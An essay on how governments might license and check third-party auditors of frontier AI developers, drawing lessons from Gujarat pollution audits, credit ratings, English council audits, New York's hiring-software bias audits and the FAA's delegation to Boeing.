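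Specialisation might work better. Ball imagines separate bodies for cyber risks, biological risks and the governance of AI systems that improve themselves. If each body audited all five developers, it would lose only a fifth of its revenue when a client left, and the client would have no other auditor to turn to. But each body would be a monopoly, without the competition that was supposed to produce better methods and lower prices. With only five clients to serve, a frontier auditor would struggle to have competitors and still be fairly independent of its clients.

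### Would government inspectors be simpler?

If competition is weak anyway, the government could do the assessments itself. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, makes this argument about OpenAI's June 2026 policy blueprint, which would have CAISI certify private assessors. Khan compares the plan with FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for US federal agencies and uses private assessors because there are too many assessments for officials to handle. That reason hardly applies when there are roughly five frontier laboratories.

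Khan thinks government assessment could be faster to set up, since a pool of qualified private auditors does not yet exist. It could also be more independent, because the company would not be paying its assessor. It would also keep the work close to the classified information some tests require. She allows that the number of assessments could grow as companies release more versions and use more models internally, which would make a mix of public and private assessors reasonable.

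Her argument also undercuts Hadfield and Clark's claim that a regulatory market would save officials effort because the government could supervise five or ten private regulators instead of, say, 1,000 companies. At the frontier, it would supervise perhaps three auditors instead of five developers. That would save very little effort, particularly if officials had to retest models to check the auditors' work.

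Ball, however, reports that in the months before his essay, senior officials dismissed a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him. The rest of its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of that period. An agency in that condition could not assess five laboratories quickly, and its independence from the companies would matter little if it were not also independent of politicians. Khan herself notes that faster hiring rules would not close the pay gap with industry.

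But the same troubles would affect a government that licensed auditors. The June draft of the Great American AI Act gave that job to CAISI, which has been unable to keep a director and is unlikely to judge auditors' methods well. Private auditors could at least keep working with their existing clients while CAISI was in disarray, but only until an auditor needed to be replaced.

### Repairs to the June draft

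Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI supports licensed auditors but thought the June draft should not pass as written. His main objection was to its broad preemption of state AI laws. He judged that the harm from this outweighed the benefits of the rest of the draft, and wanted it narrowed. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he compares the draft's auditing rules with Illinois's SB 315, which requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and to follow generally accepted standards. When developers pay their auditors under such loose rules, he expects auditors to compete to cause developers the least trouble. The federal draft would let CAISI write rules on conflicts of interest, funding and the minimum content of an assessment, and revoke the licences of auditors who broke them.

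Bullock also found it unclear whether CAISI could act against a developer that cooperated fully with an audit but changed nothing after its auditor reported that its safeguards were inadequate. CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records. Bullock wants the statute to settle explicitly whether it could also act on inadequate safeguards, because courts have become sceptical of agencies that infer such powers from general language. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power to halt models would cover such a case only if the inadequate safeguards created an imminent catastrophic risk.

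Another of his fixes would protect employees who report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law. The draft protected only employees who reported violations of federal law, so an engineer who warned officials about a legal but reckless training run would have had no protection under it. This matters for audits because employees can tell an auditor where to look.

### One office above every auditor

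Licensing auditors spreads the work of oversight among several organisations, but it can leave the power in one place. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would decide which IVOs to admit and remove. An official could question an auditor's licence to press it to be lenient with a favoured developer or harsh with a disfavoured one, without issuing an order to either developer. This also weakens Ball's point about foreign acceptance, since a European regulator may doubt the independence of an auditor whose licence an American official can revoke.

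Licensing auditors is still less centralised than licensing developers. Officials would not decide on each release, and auditors could disagree with them. Several auditors using different methods might also catch flaws that a single inspectorate would miss. How much their methods differ would depend on the licensing criteria. If the office required a detailed list of tests, all the auditors would run the same tests and miss the same flaws. Hadfield and Clark warn that politicians may start dictating methods after an accident, instead of judging outcomes.

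Their own plan would also divide the licensing power, with nations, states and cities each licensing private regulators. Connecticut has begun to do so. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay critical of IVOs, reports that a law enacted there in spring 2026 lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five of them in a pilot programme. An auditor that lost its federal licence for political reasons could keep working under a state one. But the FRONTIER Act's original bar on new state audit duties would leave little room for a second system that could require audits.

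Congress could also restrain a single licensing office by giving auditors fixed terms, requiring published reasons for a revocation and letting a court review the decision before it took effect. Ball mentions a council of appointed officials as an alternative to an agency, which would at least require several people to agree. The FRONTIER Act already has a partial safeguard, because the auditors who carry out its annual compliance audits need no licence. They would keep their access to a developer's records even if the Under Secretary removed every IVO, but nobody would then judge whether the developer's safety framework was adequate.

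## Whether auditors paid by the firms they audit can be trusted

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and pay their own auditors, so a developer that disliked a report could hire a different firm next time, even if the auditors were licensed. A central body could reduce auditors' incentive to please developers by choosing the auditor, setting the fee or repeating some of the auditor's measurements. The best evidence on whether these measures work comes from an experiment on factories in western India. The evidence from credit ratings, English council audits and New York City's audits of hiring software is weaker, but it shows other ways private auditing can fail.

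### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required private pollution audits since 1996, when its High Court ordered them because government inspections had failed to control pollution. Each highly polluting plant had to hire an audit firm every year. The auditors visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

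Gujarat's system was strict on paper. Plants operated under an environmental consent, and the board could close those that broke its terms. The board also certified the auditors, re-examined them every two years and could strike off any that filed inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The state therefore came close to licensing both the polluters and their auditors.

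*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants, auditors and officials all said the information in pollution audits was unreliable. Plants and auditors said that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. Proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors cannot have been taking all the readings they reported.

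The economists and the board put a randomly chosen 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat into a reformed system for two years from 2009. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the work and left a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The paper calls these repeat readings back-checks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

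The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of these plants, without having told the auditors that back-checks were possible.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 240 | 233 |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Average fee | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
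| Dust readings reported just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit in back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for dust in their chimney gases, while the back-checks found that 59% of plants exceeded it. "Just under" in the table means between 75% and 100% of the limit. A reading in that range makes a plant look compliant but not suspiciously clean, and auditors seem to have reported such readings by default, even for some plants that were much cleaner.

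The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but some continued, as the remaining cluster of dust readings shows. Firms that audited plants in both groups at the same time reported more honestly on those in the reformed system, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest auditors. This is encouraging for AI because a country with only three frontier auditors cannot do without two of them, even if those two give in to pressure.

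Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. Six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the economists' research centre, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group enlarge the estimate. Capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

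The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which mostly stayed above the limit. These plants were also the most likely to be punished. The board threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits changed a plant's behaviour when the plant expected the regulator to act on them.

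The reform also did not significantly change the share of plants that submitted no audit report. In each group, roughly three in ten plants submitted none in a given year, some because they claimed exemption or had closed.

The board regulated both groups of plants, and both used certified auditors, so the experiment did not test licensing. It shows that audits can be very bad under a licensing regime, and that a regulator can improve them by controlling how auditors are appointed, paid and checked. The regulator could have made these reforms without the power to license plants, though the threat of closure probably made the plants take the audits more seriously.

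### Which part of the reform mattered

The experiment introduced random assignment, the central pool, the back-checks and the accuracy bonus together. The sample was too small to test each one separately, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from each.

Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the reform depended on each other. A generous fixed fee would do little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the measurements. Without back-checks, an auditor could invent the readings and keep the money or share it with the plant.

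The evidence on two parts of the reform is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, interrupting a steady decline. The economists did not randomise the bonus, so something else that changed at the start of the year could explain the jump. Audit firms also reported more accurately on plants in the comparison group soon after one of their clients there was back-checked. Both results suggest that auditors' accuracy depends a good deal on whether they expect somebody to repeat their work.

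The reform's later history is therefore disappointing. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from an organisation that helped fund the experiment, reports that the board's leaders approved the changes in 2012 but had to wait for the High Court. In 2015 the board introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state, using software that prevents officials and auditors from choosing who audits whom. Four years later it had still not introduced on-site back-checks, and its officials were reading the audit reports instead. A careful reader may notice implausible numbers but cannot tell an invented reading just below the limit from a real one.

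J-PAL writes that the board "integrated the tested reforms into its strategy", which is too generous if the back-checks are missing. Gujarat adopted a reduced version of the policy that produced the 80% fall, and nobody has published a comparable experiment on that version. Officials did not tell 3ie why they left out the back-checks. The brief suggests a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. Cost alone is a poor excuse, since the economists estimated that the whole reform cost around $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, that its benefits were worth $7,300.

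Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted widely on versions of the scheme but kept rules under which plants certify their own compliance. Neither state had a body of private auditors or a court order requiring audits. An AI regulator would be in a similar position, because it would have to create an auditing profession before it could reform it.

### Random auditors, but not random targets

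A second experiment with the same Gujarat board suggests that regulators should not assign everything at random. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*) doubled the rate at which government inspectors visited some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, because the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose.

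When the board could choose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to pollute most. It might visit one of these ten times a year, while half of all plants received less than one visit a year. The economists used the experiment to build a model of the board's choices. They found that the board knew rather little about what each plant emitted, but estimated that its targeted inspections still reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

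The two results are compatible. Choosing the auditor at random stops the client from picking a friendly one and loses little if the auditors are all competent, whereas choosing the target at random makes no use of what experienced officials know. An AI regulator could assign a developer's auditor at random and still tell that auditor to spend most of its time on, say, the model the company is using to write its own training code.

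### Credit ratings and the value of an official stamp

A credit rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower usually pays for the rating, much as a developer would pay for an audit. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, began to officially recognise certain agencies and use their ratings to decide how much capital brokers had to hold against the bonds they owned. Other regulators later included ratings in their rules for banks, insurers and investment funds.

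The legal scholar Frank Partnoy argues that this turned ratings into "regulatory licences". He means that a rating from a recognised agency confers legal privileges, although the agency is private and the rating is formally only an opinion. If an insurer may hold only highly rated bonds, a company that wants to borrow from it has to buy a rating, even if the insurer's own analysts consider the rating worthless. The agency can therefore keep its customers even after losing its reputation for accuracy.

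The same could happen to any AI certificate that carries a legal benefit. A developer would pay for a certificate to get the lawsuit defence in California's SB 813, whether or not the certificate gave much information about the model, and would have a strong reason to look for the certifier that granted it most easily.

More competition does not seem to have improved credit ratings. Moody's and S&P dominated the industry until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival in the 1990s. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that the two older agencies' ratings got worse as Fitch expanded. Their ratings rose, moved less closely with the interest rates that investors demanded, and became poorer predictors of default. The last two changes matter because higher ratings alone might only have meant that companies had become safer. According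 to a Harvard Business School summary reproduced by beSpacific (2010), a law and technology site, one possible cause is that competition gave the agencies less reason to protect their reputations.

The evidence is observational, and Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have deteriorated anyway. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that competition will improve private overseers. Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets would avoid the problem only if officials noticed when a private regulator fell short. AI audits are harder to check than credit ratings, which can eventually be compared with whether the borrower repaid or defaulted.

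Duflo and colleagues describe two studies of credit rating agencies. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang looked inside a single agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt products more accurately than the more commercially minded team that rated them. The agency evidently had analysts who could have produced more accurate ratings than the ones it sold.

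Reforms in finance have mostly left clients free to choose who audits or rates them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board but did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had wanted it to. In 2008 the New York attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required borrowers to pay up front, which makes it harder for them to withhold the fee after seeing a rating they dislike. Borrowers could still choose another agency the next time. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

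### Late audits of English councils

England did once have a central body that appointed auditors. The Audit Commission chose the auditors of local councils until the government abolished it in 2015. Auditors later fell so far behind that the government had to make a plan to clear the backlog, and some councils ended up with accounts on which the auditor had given no opinion. (Accountants call this a disclaimer. It means that the auditor lacked the evidence to judge whether the accounts were right.)

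The law let English councils pick their own auditors, but almost all joined a national scheme in which a company set up by the councils' own association made the appointments. Letting councils choose therefore does little to explain the unfinished audits. England no longer had a single body responsible for the whole system. *Local audit reform*, the UK government's own account, attributes the problem to oversight split across several organisations, too few auditors, and complicated requirements for the accounts and the audits. These causes have little to do with auditors going easy on their clients, and they could keep even a fully independent auditor from finishing.

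The government is trying to fix this by centralising again. The English Devolution and Community Empowerment Act, which became law in April 2026, creates a Local Audit Office to oversee and coordinate the system. In March, the minister Alison McGovern told Parliament that the office would take on powers then scattered across several bodies. She was answering a question that gave autumn 2026 as the date for its establishment (Parallel Parliament, *Local Audit Office*, 2026). In July, legislation.gov.uk still marked the detailed amendments to local audit law in *English Devolution and Community Empowerment Act 2026, Schedule 36* (2026) as prospective, meaning not yet in effect.

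The office will do more than appoint auditors. UK Parliament's *English Devolution and Community Empowerment Bill* includes new appointment arrangements and a register of audit providers, and allows the public sector to carry out audits. The *Local Audit Transition Plan* presents public audit provision partly as a way to address the shortage of auditors. It also calls for a structured way to escalate an auditor's serious concerns, so that warnings in a report are followed up.

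If the office carries out audits itself, a section of the amended law headed *Providers of audit services* (2026) will require it to arrange for independent people to inspect its work and send their reports to the responsible minister. This rule is useful to borrow because Khan and others would have government staff assess frontier developers directly, and a public assessor can also be careless or reluctant to embarrass its own minister.

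For AI, the English case is mainly a warning about capacity. A licensing authority could take the choice of auditor away from developers and then find that no auditor was available. Late accounts have few immediate consequences for a council, which can keep collecting the rubbish. But a developer with a finished model and a competitor a month behind would press the authority hard to waive the audit.

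### Bias audits in New York City

The United States has no national audit regime for hiring software, so New York City created a local one. The city enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and has enforced it since July 2023. The law covers software that screens candidates for jobs or promotion. Employers that use such software must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the software, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Employers that break the law face civil penalties.

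The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no ratio at which an employer must stop using the software. This ought to reduce the pressure on auditors to falsify bad results, though publishing them may still embarrass the employer or attract a discrimination lawsuit.

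Auditors have other ways to be lenient. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on access and evidence in AI auditing, points out that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also let auditors leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as they disclose the omission. If the ratio for women was 0.7 in one year and 0.9 in the next, an audit of the second year alone would be misleading even though its figure was accurate.

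Companies that do the audits also see problems. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) draw on audits they collected and on their own auditing software. They describe problems with the data, the choice of demographic groups tested, and the metrics. They work for Eticas.ai, which sells auditing, so they benefit commercially from a demand for better audits, though they could also have kept quiet and sold the minimum the law requires.

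A larger problem is that many employers seem not to have published an audit at all. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) found that few of the employers it examined had posted one. This does not prove that the rest broke the law, because the law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer with no posted audit is ignoring the law or has no software to audit.

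Somebody with the power to demand records could tell the two apart. The city gave enforcement to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the department had found one. Some of the 17 may have an innocent explanation, but even if half did, the department would have missed most of the rest.

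The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city has promised improvements. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how such software affects employees.

New York shows that a city can create a market for AI audits without a national licence, but also that a mandate achieves little when the enforcer doesn't look for companies that ignore it. A national agency might have enforced the mandate better, but this isn't guaranteed, and it took a second public body, at state level, to discover how bad the city's enforcement was. Compliance would be easier to check for frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act's top tier has about five companies, so an official could check in an afternoon whether each had filed an audit. It would be harder to find a smaller developer that had crossed the computing threshold without reporting it.

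### Choosing and paying an AI auditor

A regulator could cheaply copy Gujarat's random assignment. Each frontier developer would get an auditor chosen at random from those qualified, and could not dismiss that auditor. With only three auditors, the draw would leave little uncertainty, and a developer could try to stay on good terms with all of them. But it could no longer punish a strict one by dismissing it. In the earlier calculation for five clients, losing one could cost a frontier auditor half its revenue, so protection from dismissal matters more in AI than in a market with hundreds of plants.

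The assignment would have to last longer than a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms where an auditor has to invest heavily in understanding a client, as when an accountant learns a company's books. An AI auditor needs months to learn how a developer trains, tests and releases its models. A fixed term of perhaps three or four years would give it time to use that knowledge, but would also give its staff time to make friends at the company and start thinking about jobs there. A ban on taking a job with a client for a year or two afterwards would help, though in such a small field it might put some people off auditing.

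Pooled payment is also feasible. Developers could pay a levy, based on their revenue or spending, into a pool that pays the auditors. Setting the auditors' fee would be harder than it was in Gujarat, where officials could work it out from sampling charges and laboratory prices. Nobody knows what a thorough frontier audit costs, and Brundage and colleagues offer only loose estimates. A fee set too low would recreate the conditions in which Gujarat's auditors skipped the measurements.

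Audit prices could help regulators spot inadequate audits even if developers kept paying auditors directly. Brundage and colleagues expect a moderate-assurance audit to cost at least $1 million. If a developer paid $200,000 for what it described as one, even a regulator who didn't understand the model would have reason to suspect that the auditor had left something out. The FRONTIER Act could require developers to report what they pay, which would be a small change. Reporting prices in Gujarat would have exposed the problem there years before the experiment did.

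### Repeating an AI audit

Back-checks are harder to transfer to AI audits. In Gujarat, a second team measured the same pollutant in the same place with the same technique, typically ten days after the first. If auditors' readings were consistently lower than the back-checks, somebody was probably cheating.

Suppose an AI auditor makes 300 attempts to get dangerous instructions out of a model and succeeds 3 times, while a second team succeeds 21 times in 300 attempts. The first auditor may have been protecting its client, but the second team may have had a better chemist or used a recently published trick, or the developer may have changed a filter between tests. Revoking the first auditor's licence on this evidence would be unfair, and fear of losing a licence this way might push every auditor towards the same standard tests.

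A regulator could help distinguish dishonest reporting from poor methods. It could require the developer to keep an exact copy of the system the auditor tested, and the auditor to keep a record of every test and answer. Rerunning those tests on the copy would show whether the auditor had reported honestly, though imperfectly, because the system does not always give the same answer twice. Having another team test the copy afresh would check whether the auditor's methods were good. An auditor found to be dishonest could lose its licence, while one with poor methods might only have to improve them.

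Regulators could also test auditors with deliberately planted flaws. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which a monitor's employer randomly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. They did not need this in Gujarat because pollution varies by itself. In AI, a developer working with the regulator could weaken one safeguard in the version it sends to the auditor, without telling the auditor which. An auditor that missed it could not blame changes to the filters. But this only tests whether auditors can find the kinds of flaw somebody thought to plant, and the regulator would have to trust the developer not to give the auditor a hint.

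The small number of audits also limits what a regulator can learn about each auditor. Duflo and colleagues had more than 13,000 pollutant readings from audit reports, so errors in individual measurements largely cancelled out. If five developers each had four releases a year, there would be only 20 audits. With three auditors, a regulator could not sensibly pay a bonus to the most accurate half, and one unlucky result would have too much influence on its assessment of an auditor.

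On the other hand, there would be so few audits that every one could be repeated, rather than just a sample. The largest developers could easily afford this. The main limit would be the number of qualified people, since the second team would need much the same skills as the first.

The second auditor would also need to be independent of the first. Three audit firms that took turns checking one another would soon see the advantage of being lenient. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that did the back-checks were never allowed to audit the plants in the study, but the economists still worried that back-checkers and auditors might start to collude over a longer period. The closest equivalents for AI would be a government laboratory, or university groups that agreed not to sell audits to developers.

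### Measuring what has no agreed unit

The Gujarat reforms made auditors report readings more truthfully against a fixed limit, such as 150 milligrams of dust per cubic metre. Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs would judge whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", and two honest experts could disagree about that after studying the same evidence. An auditor that wanted to please its client could call a worrying result inconclusive, or describe a weak safeguard as adequate for now, without falsifying anything, and no back-check would catch it.

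However, an AI audit also contains many plain facts, such as whether the company ran its tests on the final version of the model and whether the people who had to approve the release signed before launch. A second team can verify these from records, and the evidence from Gujarat applies to them fairly directly. It applies much less to the auditor's overall judgement. Random assignment and pooled pay might still help by removing the motive to shade that judgement, but nobody could measure whether they had worked. This is a reason to make auditors publish their factual findings separately from their conclusions, so that other experts can judge whether the findings support the conclusions.

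## What happens when a licensing authority relies on private checkers

Aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants have needed official approval for decades. Private checking continued in all three sectors, and regulators came to depend heavily on some of it. Some checkers have closer ties than others to the companies they check.

| Sector | Who gives permission | Who does the private checking | Who pays for it |
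|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, United States | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The manufacturer's own employees | The manufacturer |
| Higher-risk medical devices, European Union | A notified body, usually a private firm | The same notified body | The manufacturer |
| Lower-risk medical devices, United States | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | An outside reviewer, if the manufacturer wants one | The manufacturer |
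| Nuclear plants, United States | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body | Plant owners, jointly |

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

An American manufacturer needs the FAA's approval before it can sell a new aircraft. The company has to show that the design complies with the safety rules, and the agency has to find that it does. Federal law lets the FAA delegate much of its role, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years. Many of its delegates work for the manufacturer, which pays and supervises them while they carry out inspections and tests and certify compliance on the agency's behalf.

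Unlike third-party auditors, these delegates work for the company they check, so one who upsets Boeing may lose a promotion or a job. An audit firm that upsets a client may lose part of its revenue.

The FAA delegates because it cannot match the manufacturers' staff. An aviation blog post, View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, reports that the agency has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has 40,000 or more engineers. Aviation authorities in other countries also delegate. US airlines had a very good safety record while the FAA was delegating, with only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018.

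The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how delegation failed in one approval. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But its figures on delegation and staffing come from the Transportation Department's inspector general and from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a study the FAA commissioned.

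The FAA used to appoint individual engineers as delegates, who each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which authorises a company instead. An experienced company such as Boeing chooses its own delegates with little FAA involvement. Boeing's managers and advisers passed information between the delegates and the agency's engineers, which spared the FAA many routine inquiries. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that delegates once knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check had disappeared.

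The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep novel or safety-critical designs for its own staff. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91, or almost nine-tenths. The FAA at first kept the safety documents for a new piece of flight control software, but later delegated those too.

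### What the FAA did not know

That software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Faulty sensor readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

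The House committee traced several facts that people at Boeing knew and the responsible FAA staff did not.

| When | What Boeing knew | What happened to the information |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Calling MCAS a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training | Boeing chose to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a delegate approved |
| 2015–2018 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result "catastrophic" | Several delegates knew, but none told the FAA |
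| March 2016 | Boeing had redesigned MCAS | The FAA office that oversaw Boeing learned of the change only after the first crash |
| June 2016 | A delegate questioned the effect of MCAS activating repeatedly | Boeing found no real breach of requirements and made minor changes; the FAA did not hear of the concern |
| 2017 | A warning about disagreement between the two angle sensors did not work on most of the fleet | A delegate did not tell the FAA, and Boeing kept delivering the aircraft |

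Boeing disputes the first item. Its lawyer wrote to the committee that the team had agreed to keep using the name MCAS. But according to the record of that decision, Boeing would use the name internally and call the system an addition to "speed trim" externally.

The delegates had raised some of these problems with colleagues, who explained them away. No rule specifically required delegates to tell the FAA about a worrying test result if it did not breach a requirement. A delegate could therefore follow the rules without telling the agency the most important fact about the aircraft.

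Better information might have prevented the crashes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that FAA engineers who fully understood MCAS would probably have seen that it could overpower the other flight controls. But this conclusion has the benefit of hindsight, and regulators don't always act on the dangers they know about. The House committee also found that senior FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts over the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

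The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An audit that checked only whether they had followed the process could have found no problems with the 737 MAX.

### Forty-five officials and 1,500 delegates

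The FAA's Boeing office had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to oversee roughly 1,500 delegates. If each engineer worked 1,800 hours a year, all on oversight, each delegate would get about 29 hours. The engineers had less time than that because they also did the certification work the FAA had kept. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that each Boeing aircraft programme had two technical staff assigned to it, and that some of them were new to the work.

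A staff shortage also affects what an overseer looks for. In 2015, the inspector general found that the FAA's checks on delegating companies often caught minor problems such as paperwork errors and missed risks to critical systems. In February 2017, a month before the 737 MAX was approved, unions representing FAA staff warned that audits after certification were unlikely to find unsafe features. They argued that the agency was moving its engineers away from the stage when they could still change a design.

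Boeing's delegates were under pressure too. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. When the FAA later surveyed its own aviation safety staff, 56% of respondents in the branch that certifies aircraft said outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the safety staff answered, and the unhappy ones may have been more likely to reply, but the Boeing survey also found signs of pressure.

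The FAA's ordinary penalties were too small to change much. By 2015 it had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing, and it settled them for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if the company broke the agreement. Boeing's gross profits over roughly the same period exceeded $80 billion. The agency could also remove a bad delegate, but it rarely did, and one removal took more than three years.

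### Repairs after the crashes

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. It gave the FAA a role in approving individual delegates and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the Act also told the FAA to set a standard for manufacturers' safety management systems, the procedures a company uses to find and reduce its own risks. The FAA had previously left these systems voluntary.

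The Act also ordered an outside review, published in 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. After more than 250 interviews and seven surveys, the panel found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its delegates, which left fewer opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still punish a delegate through pay or the ranking that decides whom the company furloughs first. Some delegates doubted they could report a problem safely. Senator Cantwell's office said the same year that interference was still occurring, even though the Act had put the FAA in charge of the delegates.

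A reorganisation is unlikely to remove this problem completely. As long as Boeing sets a delegate's salary, someone at Boeing can lower it for reasons that look innocent. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations. The Department of Transportation OIG still lists two of its own 14 recommendations from 2021 as open. One would update the rule for approving changed versions of old aircraft, under which the FAA certified the 737 MAX.

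The agency has also taken work back. After the crashes, it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. View from the Wing reports that officials tried to return the work to Boeing in 2023, and that the inspector general later found they had no objective criteria for doing so. For the 787, they had relied on three inspections. The plan stalled after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024.

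The second attempt was more careful. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months, the agency reported comparable findings on production quality from Boeing's weeks and its own. It announced that Boeing could resume issuing all the certificates on 20 July (FAA, 2026).

This is a weaker test than Gujarat's surprise back-checks, because Boeing and the FAA certified different aircraft, and Boeing knew which weeks it was responsible for and that the FAA would compare them with its own. An airworthiness certificate also confirms only that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to operate. MCAS, the dangerous part of the 737 MAX, was in the approved design, so the comparison is little evidence of whether Boeing's delegates would now report a similar flaw.

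### Breast implants and a certifier that did not have to look

In the EU, the private checkers for higher-risk medical devices are independent firms called notified bodies, which national governments designate. A manufacturer hires one and needs its certificate to sell the device anywhere in the EU. Governments supervise these firms and can act against unsafe devices, but they do not review each device before sale. This system delegates more than the FRONTIER Act would, because the Act would not make an IVO's approval a condition of release.

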